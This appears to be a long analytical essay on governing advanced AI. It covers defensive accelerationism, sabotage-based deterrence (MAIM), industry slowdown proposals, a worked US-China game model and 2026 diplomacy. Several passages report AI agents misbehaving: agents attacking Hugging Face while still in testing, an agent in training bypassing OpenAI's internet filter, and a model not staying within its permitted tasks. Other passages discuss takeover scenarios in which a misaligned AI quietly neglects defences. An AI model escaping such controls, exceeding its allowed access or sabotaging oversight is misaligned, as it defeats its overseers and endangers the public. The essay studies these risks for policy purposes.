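In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They argue that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, access to capable models. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had counted on it would have few other defences. They also fear that restrictions would concentrate the market. If most products run on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

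Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen, especially when a less restrictive remedy is available.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal government procedures, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

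They accept some measures that fit this description, but the more of the marks apply, the stronger the justification they want. A ban on superintelligence clearly has the first two marks but need not have the third, since a legislature can pass a ban or approve a treaty in the ordinary way. But the test can't settle the larger dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether a less restrictive remedy exists. Supporters of a ban would also argue that nobody can wait for proof of a harm that might kill everyone.

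The concern about freedom has historical precedent. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The law that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. These cases are a good reason to distrust broad controls on information. They are less relevant to AI systems that can act by themselves, since neither a bomb recipe nor an encryption program can do that.

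Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the controls to keep growing. To hold back a fixed capability, they argue, governments would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and limit online access to private models. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strict controls to state in advance where they would stop. The MIRI draft gives numerical limits on compute but allows the coalition to change them later.

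Their comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and that rivals can match frontier capabilities within months. This is a strong objection to trying to keep a fixed level of capability from terrorists. But frontier training still needs large numbers of specialised chips. Rivals also catch up quickly because nobody has stopped them, whereas a joint halt would bind both the United States and China. So the objection to nonproliferation does not by itself refute the case for an international ban.

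Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have not invested in resilience because it requires many people to act together. Lawmakers have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to warn schools, hospitals and power companies and help them improve their defences. In the United States, decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made this difficult. A president can act against a few AI companies much more easily, for instance under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Many people also find it satisfying to put the burden on the companies that create the risk.

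This explanation is plausible, but it is also a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal, because a government that struggles with ordinary policy may build its defences too late. They accept this but answer that the government has to get better at ordinary policy anyway, since AI will not be the last technology with dangerous uses. A treaty would not avoid the problem, because the same government would have to approve and enforce it.

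### Speeding up protective technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants people to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. He calls this d/acc, or defensive accelerationism. He introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means that developers should speed up some technologies more than others.

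Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues for combining defence, decentralisation and acceleration by showing what goes wrong when one is missing. If developers speed up everything, attackers benefit too, and someone may offer protection from them and then hold power permanently. If a central authority runs the defences, it can become the danger. If a society tries to slow technology in general, it loses the benefits of growth and falls behind whoever cheats. Buterin accepts that restraint can work for a time, and counts nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far, but he does not expect such restraint to last forever.

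Buterin illustrates the goal with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Filters and ventilation already keep the air in most buildings fairly clean. Within a day of scientists identifying the new virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. About 60 per cent of people follow advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if infected, and the disease disappears in two months. Nobody needs to find the person who released a virus or control who may use AI. Some of the work has begun. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin, his essay inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for defensive technology.

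Buterin takes superintelligence more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and thinks it could arrive in five years or in fifty. The criticism he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety, who argued that defensive technology would be a good plan with half a century to prepare, but that with only a few years the world also has to slow down the dangerous work. His first answer is legal liability for the harm AI causes, which would fall on its users and developers and on the owners of any equipment it takes over during a catastrophe. This would give laboratories and data centres a strong financial reason to improve their security. If liability was not enough, he would support a temporary worldwide cut in available compute. He calls both measures stopgaps and admits that liability would not restrain armies.

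The three positions therefore lead to different policies:

| | Adaptation buffers | AI as normal technology | Defensive accelerationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason to build defences | Dangerous capabilities will spread anyway | Central controls are fragile and threaten freedom | Safety should not depend on who is in charge |
| Acceptable limits on AI | Delays in wide release, and perhaps controls on frontier systems | Transparency rules, and perhaps testing before release | Liability, and limits on advanced hardware if necessary |
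| Open-weight models | Useful, but better released after a delay | Generally good for competition and defence | Useful for spreading power, but no reason to speed up the frontier |
| AI takeover | Outside the argument | A speculative risk that the same defences would reduce | A real risk that good defences could reduce |

### Does the argument extend to superintelligence?

The main objection to the case for defence is that its supporters draw their conclusions from the threat of hackers and terrorists, then apply them to superintelligence. Toner avoids this objection by leaving AI takeover out of her argument.

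Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. Some of their measures are practical, such as requiring human approval for the most important decisions and removing an AI system that has made harmful ones. But they also list work to ensure that AI systems act as people wish even when nobody can supervise them effectively. This is the alignment problem, so their defence cannot replace a solution to alignment, because it depends on one.

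Narayanan and Kapoor think that secure infrastructure will resist a misaligned AI as well as a human attacker, and that organisations will notice bad behaviour long before they give a system important work. In their example, if a robot steals paperclips because someone asked it to fetch them quickly, its makers will shut it down and redesign it. They regard deceptive AI, which behaves well only until it has enough power, as an engineering problem that better AI will help to solve. The break-ins of 2026 are a problem for this view because the agents did their damage while developers were still testing them.

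They call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the true risk might be zero, and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until new measurements settled the question. The comparison is fair, but it does not justify relaxing in the meantime, because measurements can also show that an asteroid is going to hit.

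Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their policies, particularly promoting open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend that governments pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course on open-weight models would be difficult, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Buterin (2025) offers a better reply in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though people cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest can install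 air filters and virus detectors. A superintelligence would then face a society with very powerful AI of its own, which would be much harder to attack than society today.

Buterin gives rough figures for an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter, early warning to infected people might cut it to a third of that, and stronger immune defences might divide it by a further 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, each would now infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. The figures are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures do not overlap. Buterin admits that these measures would not stop tiny killer drones or mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

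But on his view the defences could work by deterring the AI, even if they could not defeat it. A system that already holds a powerful position could lose it if an attack failed even partly, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking. This standard is much easier to meet than complete protection, and it is the most persuasive part of his argument. Deterrence would work less well against an AI that expected people to shut it down soon, which would have little to lose, or against one that could wait until the defences had weakened.

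Buterin argues that defence can succeed only if a harmful AI does not control everyone's physical security, cannot disable all the defences at once by hacking, and does not persuade people that they have no need to defend themselves. He hopes that software developers with powerful AI will eventually find nearly all the serious flaws in critical programs before releasing them. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have AI assistants that are loyal to them, starting with politicians, officials and programmers. He accepts that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

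Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular plan of attack, including a biological one, if it prepared in time, but he doubts that one would exist. In his scenario nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so people can't be given loyal assistants, and the misaligned systems can quietly neglect the defences that would stop them. He thinks even a friendly AI would probably lose if it were six months behind.

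In the same discussion, Tom Davidson replied that six months matters less if both a takeover and the building of physical defences against it take years. He also suggested that human experts could catch sabotage by drawing up their own list of promising defences and seeing which ones the AI had left out. Kokotajlo answered that by then the company's leaders would trust the AI, and a few suspicious employees could not change their minds. Davidson's check could expose a careless saboteur, but it works only if the experts can recognise the defences that matter and somebody with authority acts on the result.

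Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of MIRI, questioned whether defensive AI can be expected to stay ahead of harmful AI. If it can, he asked, why had nobody already built a system to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI? One missing product proves little, but governments' neglect of resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe, is another reason for doubt.

Buterin shows that a superintelligence would not automatically win against a prepared world. His argument requires several capable developers close to the frontier and at least one AI that people can trust, and nobody knows whether the world will have either. Having more developers near the frontier also creates more chances for misuse and loss of control. Slower progress would ease these problems by giving people more time to work on alignment and install defences. Buterin himself thinks superintelligence would be less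 dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and he favours some form of treaty on the most advanced hardware. The secure chips he wants for defence could help inspectors verify compliance. He considers military projects the main source of risk and insists that such a treaty must cover them, though he expects governments to try to exempt them.

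## Deterrence by sabotage and temporary slowdown

Two other approaches fall between a worldwide ban and defending society against whatever AI arrives. Rival states might hold each other back by threatening sabotage, without a treaty, or developers might slow down temporarily without giving up on more powerful AI.

### How the threat of sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper whose nonproliferation plans Toner criticises. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither nuclear power dared to attack because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

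Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it may soon have weapons that overcome China's nuclear deterrent. If it loses control, the system endangers China as well. American promises of restraint would not reassure China, because nobody could hold the United States to them afterwards. China therefore has a strong reason to sabotage the project early. Because the United States knows this, it has less reason to attempt the project. The same reasoning applies if the countries are reversed.

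The threat of sabotage works only if a state can see and damage its rival's project, and both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are currently easy to watch and to attack. Security at most AI companies is lax. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down relative to its competitors.

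They suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, as the trigger. They expect such a project would need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. The response would start with covert sabotage and could escalate through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities, with a chance for the other side to back down at each step. Because the attack comes before the project succeeds, and not in retaliation, the threat can work even if the victim never learns who attacked.

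Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to make the standoff safer. States would discuss which activities they consider intolerable, avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals suspect a rush for dominance, and gradually let inspectors take over the monitoring that spies do now. They argue that deterrence leads towards an agreement, because wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt only if they could detect and stop cheating.

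Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on nonproliferation against terrorists, who have no giant data centres to sabotage. This conflicts with the rest of the plan, because a company that protects its models well against criminals also makes them harder for a foreign government to watch and disrupt. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who favour MAIM might therefore want companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. The companies' security would have to keep out terrorists but not the Chinese state, which will get harder if AI makes small groups better hackers.

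### Unclear triggers and incomplete damage

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. AI research, however, becomes automated gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that a state could take many small steps, none of which would justify an attack by itself. A model that improves at ordinary programming probably also improves at AI research, so foreign spies may find no separate, dangerous project to watch. Even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often make a model more capable after its main training ends.

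MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it may need the inspections to see it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for precision, but it doesn't address detection. The automation of research is much less obvious than a nationwide power cut. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believed that AI systems were already beginning to help build their successors, and it would be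 hard to name the day that started.

Sabotage may also do too little damage. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI adds that developers who discover sabotage in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises where participants played the American and Chinese governments, sabotage usually slowed both sides without stopping either.

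Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose safer research methods to avoid an attack, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. These are real benefits, but they only slow the race. MIRI argues that a delay will not deter a government that expects to gain world dominance or fears that its rival will. To deter such a government, the threat would have to include punitive attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

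Delaney mentions that detonating several nuclear weapons high above the United States could set American AI back by years, because the electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics over a wide area. As this example shows, the forms of sabotage that could stop a project are clearly acts of war or close to it, while those least likely to start a war mostly cause delays.

### The risk of war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, soon after the proposal appeared. Their main warning was that each government would watch the other's AI programme with near-paranoia, without knowing when the moment of danger had come, and could start a war by mistake. They called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeats the main warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

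Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting a rival's best models. On this view, agreed warnings and inspections would reduce an existing danger.

The reply is convincing only if governments already think this way, and Mazarr reports that so far they do not seem to. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. If Mazarr is right, an official doctrine of sabotage could create the fear it is supposed to manage. If governments come to expect a sudden and decisive breakthrough, the case for having rules in advance becomes much stronger.

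Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence.

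The same figures, which are one researcher's judgement, imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That outcome includes the worst cases, but it need not mean war, since American companies might carry on in better-protected data centres. As Delaney says, whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

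A treaty does not remove the risk of war either. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed that the signatories of a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and the later MIRI draft also lets members disrupt a forbidden project. MIRI would address MAIM's weaknesses by acting much earlier, when a country makes advanced chips or gathers them in large data centres. Inspectors can see a chip factory, so a mistaken attack is less likely, and a country that knows the rule can avoid breaking it. But this approach means giving up some useful AI, and if the offender were the United States or China, enforcement would still mean attacking a nuclear power.

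### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each country would also gather better intelligence on AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and, most importantly, build resilience. That means much stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, practised disaster recovery, and data centres that a rival cannot easily destroy.

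Mazarr thinks this better reflects how the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War. Each side could retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM, by contrast, depends on the ability to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable, whereas Mazarr wants to disperse, conceal and harden them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a related proposal to strengthen the American AI industry against attack and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

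Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, in many small steps, so that no country ever gains a sudden and complete advantage. He expects the main danger to be a growing series of attacks and accidents, for which resilience is a good response. He accepts that a single, obvious threshold could change governments' calculations. His plan is weaker against loss of control. He includes work on alignment, but he also tells both countries to keep up with each other, and the data centres they protect from foreign attack would be harder for outsiders to shut down if a system inside escaped control.

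### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first 1,134 signatories included Amodei and two other co-founders of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the ability to slow down if necessary. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or say how long one should last.

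Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter's signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each participant does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. A company that slows down while its competitors continue loses customers and does little to reduce the danger. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company had helped shape the letter's wording and that pacing was in everyone's interest.

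On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, quotes his fear that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

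The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

- Companies would give independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they could check training as well as finished models and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
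- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify that they comply.

Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He did not ask for an immediate halt, though Devor reports that he favoured having governments enforce a slower pace or even a full pause. Anthropic adopted the first measure on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

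Amodei does not want China to overtake the democracies, but Scher and colleagues estimate the American lead at only about six months, and the planned slowdown would last a year or two. A slower pace would use up the lead less quickly than a pause, and Amodei wants to widen the lead through tighter controls on chips and better protection against the theft of models. Even so, the lead may well run out before the slowdown ends unless China slows down too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

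Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows everyone could help the company that is already ahead. This is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the pace and choose the evaluators, though it does not show that a slowdown is a bad idea.

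### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, but for much shorter periods. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the two-week pause affected training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

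OpenAI's next pause had no fixed end. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the company's internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks.

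These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop without waiting for its competitors, at least when its own systems have misbehaved in public. They are little evidence of whether companies would give up a year of progress to reduce a danger that has not yet appeared. Outsiders also know about the pauses mainly from the companies' own announcements, a weakness that permanent evaluators would address.

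In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards them. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. In September he had wanted companies to cooperate while lawmakers worked, because laws take time and AI moves fast. A law would bind companies that refuse to act voluntarily, but a national law would leave foreign competitors free to continue.

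### How a slowdown can serve either goal

A slowdown is a weak form of prevention by agreement. Developers accept limits and somebody checks them, but the limits are temporary or only reduce the pace. This makes the terms easier to accept, because a country that discovers after a few months that a rival has cheated has lost only part of its lead. Evaluators and inspectors would also gain experience they could apply under a stricter agreement. But a slowdown only postpones the danger if nobody solves alignment in the meantime, and Scher and colleagues fear that even five years might be too short.

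How much a slowdown helps defence depends on what it slows. If companies train new models more slowly, new dangers appear later and fewer arrive at once. But Toner's adaptation buffer starts only when a capability first appears, so delaying the capability does not necessarily lengthen the buffer. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that appeared a year late would take only a third as much compute to reproduce, so it might spread to small developers sooner after its first appearance. To prevent this, a slowdown would also have to cover research into methods that need less compute.

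Companies can lengthen the buffer more directly by keeping a finished model from the public while defenders use it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports a similar suggestion from Elon Musk, who said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities. This would help against misuse but much less against loss of control, because agents can do damage before release, as those that attacked Hugging Face did while OpenAI was still testing them.

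A slowdown cannot undo the spread of existing AI tools. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that it is too late to prevent AI hacking tools, since Chinese hackers have already used one against Taiwanese government websites. This is a weak argument against delaying more dangerous systems. It is, however, a strong reason to use the delay to improve defences. Amodei would spend the time on alignment, understanding how models work, testing, and running AI companies more carefully. Nearly all of this work takes place inside the companies, so power grids and hospitals would be no safer after the year or two unless governments paid separately to protect them.

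## Whether the United States and China would join and comply

Every plan to prevent harmful AI by agreement, from the MIRI draft to Amodei's slowdown, depends on the United States and China. Whether they would join an agreement and comply depends on how much each wants to win the AI race, how dangerous it thinks the race is, and how much it trusts the other.

### A worked example

A simple game shows how these beliefs interact. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each state chooses either to race to build superintelligence or to hold back:

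- If one state races alone, it wins and gets 10, while the other loses and gets −10.
- If both hold back, each gets 3.
- If both race, each gets 0, the average of an even chance of winning or losing.
- If anyone races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control. Both states then get −100 instead.

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too. If the United States races instead, it gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, which averages 10 − 110p. This is more than 3, so racing is better, if p is below 7/110, or about 6.4 per cent.

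If China races, the United States gets −10 − 90p on average if it holds back and −100p if it races. Racing is better for any p below 1, because American restraint can no longer prevent the catastrophe and only guarantees defeat. The same reasoning applies to China. The table gives the American payoffs for a low and a higher risk.

| American choice | p = 2%, China holds back | p = 2%, China races | p = 10%, China holds back | p = 10%, China races |
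|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −11.8 | 3 | −19 |
| Race | 7.8 | −2 | −1 | −10 |

At 2 per cent the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the AI companies that cannot risk slowing down alone. Both race and get −2, although both would get 3 if they held back. At 10 per cent they face an assurance problem. Each prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, and to race if it expects the other to race.

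The more a state fears a catastrophe, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will hold back. In this game, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than 10(1 − p)/(3 + 100p). This threshold is 93 per cent when p is 7 per cent, 69 per cent when p is 10 per cent, and 35 per cent when p is 20 per cent.

Both governments have to be frightened, though. If China puts the risk at 10 per cent and the United States puts it at 2 per cent, the United States will race, and China will race because it expects the United States to. Without some way to enforce an agreement, the less worried government determines whether both race.

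Verification can make an agreement hold even when p is below the threshold. If a state that discovers cheating starts racing too, the cheat ends up in a mutual race. With p at 2 per cent, a state then no longer gains by cheating once it thinks its rival has about an even chance of finding out in time.

But verification cannot help if a government would rather race than have any agreement. In the game, the two states are evenly matched. If the United States instead believed it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would value a mutual race at 6, before allowing for catastrophe, and would prefer it to mutual restraint whenever p was below about 2.8 per cent. It would then refuse even a treaty that nobody could break. If both governments overrate their chances, both may refuse.

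### Do states want to win, or only to survive?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China face an assurance problem, which they call a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

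They give three reasons. First, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, as Hendrycks and colleagues also argue. Second, a system that could defeat a superpower would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, which is when control is hardest. Third, even without an attack or an escape, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country, which would probably end liberal democracy.

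Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine. They therefore think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

Katzke and Futerman's result differs from a prisoner's dilemma largely because of the value they place on winning. They assume that states mainly want to avoid defeat. In the worked example, if winning were worth no more than mutual restraint, neither state would ever race against a rival that held back. If winning were worth 50, each would race against such a rival as long as the risk of catastrophe was below about 31 per cent. Some people clearly do want to win. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei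 called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI.

Even a state that only wants to survive may race if it distrusts its rival. In one example, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build superintelligence. Leaders who thought extinction much worse than Chinese dominance could decide not to, even with the same probabilities.

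Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell from civilian AI, so inspectors could check it without exposing much else. That expectation fits a secret government programme better than commercial companies whose ordinary products help to build the next generation. Katzke and Futerman consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than verification, and the diplomacy of 2026 gives some evidence of how much political will exists.

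### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue and held a first session on risks and benefits. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* attributes this account to China's commerce ministry.

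The leaders announced the dialogue at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, together with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The clearest difference is that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, but did not adopt it.

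The incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose that an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and shuts down a hospital in China. Without a warning, China might take the shutdown for a deliberate American attack. With the channel, the company tells the US government, which tells China that it was an accident and passes on whatever would help to stop the agent. The example is plausible, since VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal.

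Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such a channel would first require each government to have a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would qualify. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

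On 10 November Bessent set out his aims for the next talks, where he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. But he warned that both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

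Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) cites Xinhua as reporting that Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

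The Shenzhen agreement is useful if it makes an accidental war less likely, but it limits only how armies use AI. Either country can keep building more capable systems, and a commander who approves whatever an AI system recommends would arguably comply with it.

It is unclear whether the formal dialogue held its November round. Rediff's report and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describe what the leaders agreed but mention no separate session between Bessent and He. The leaders could meet again in December, when Trump is due to host the G20 summit in Miami.

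### What Washington and Beijing say they want

Trump wants talks with China but does not want to slow AI development. The day after Xi's visit ended, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the September summit, he had also been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

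Trump's government has instead relied on voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation.

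External auditors could eventually provide some of the evidence a treaty would need. For now, the accord gives China little reassurance, because China has no part in the audits and the companies can abandon their promises.

American export policy is moving away from mutual restraint. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer systems. In the worked example, such restrictions raise America's chance of winning, which makes an agreement more attractive to China but less attractive to the United States.

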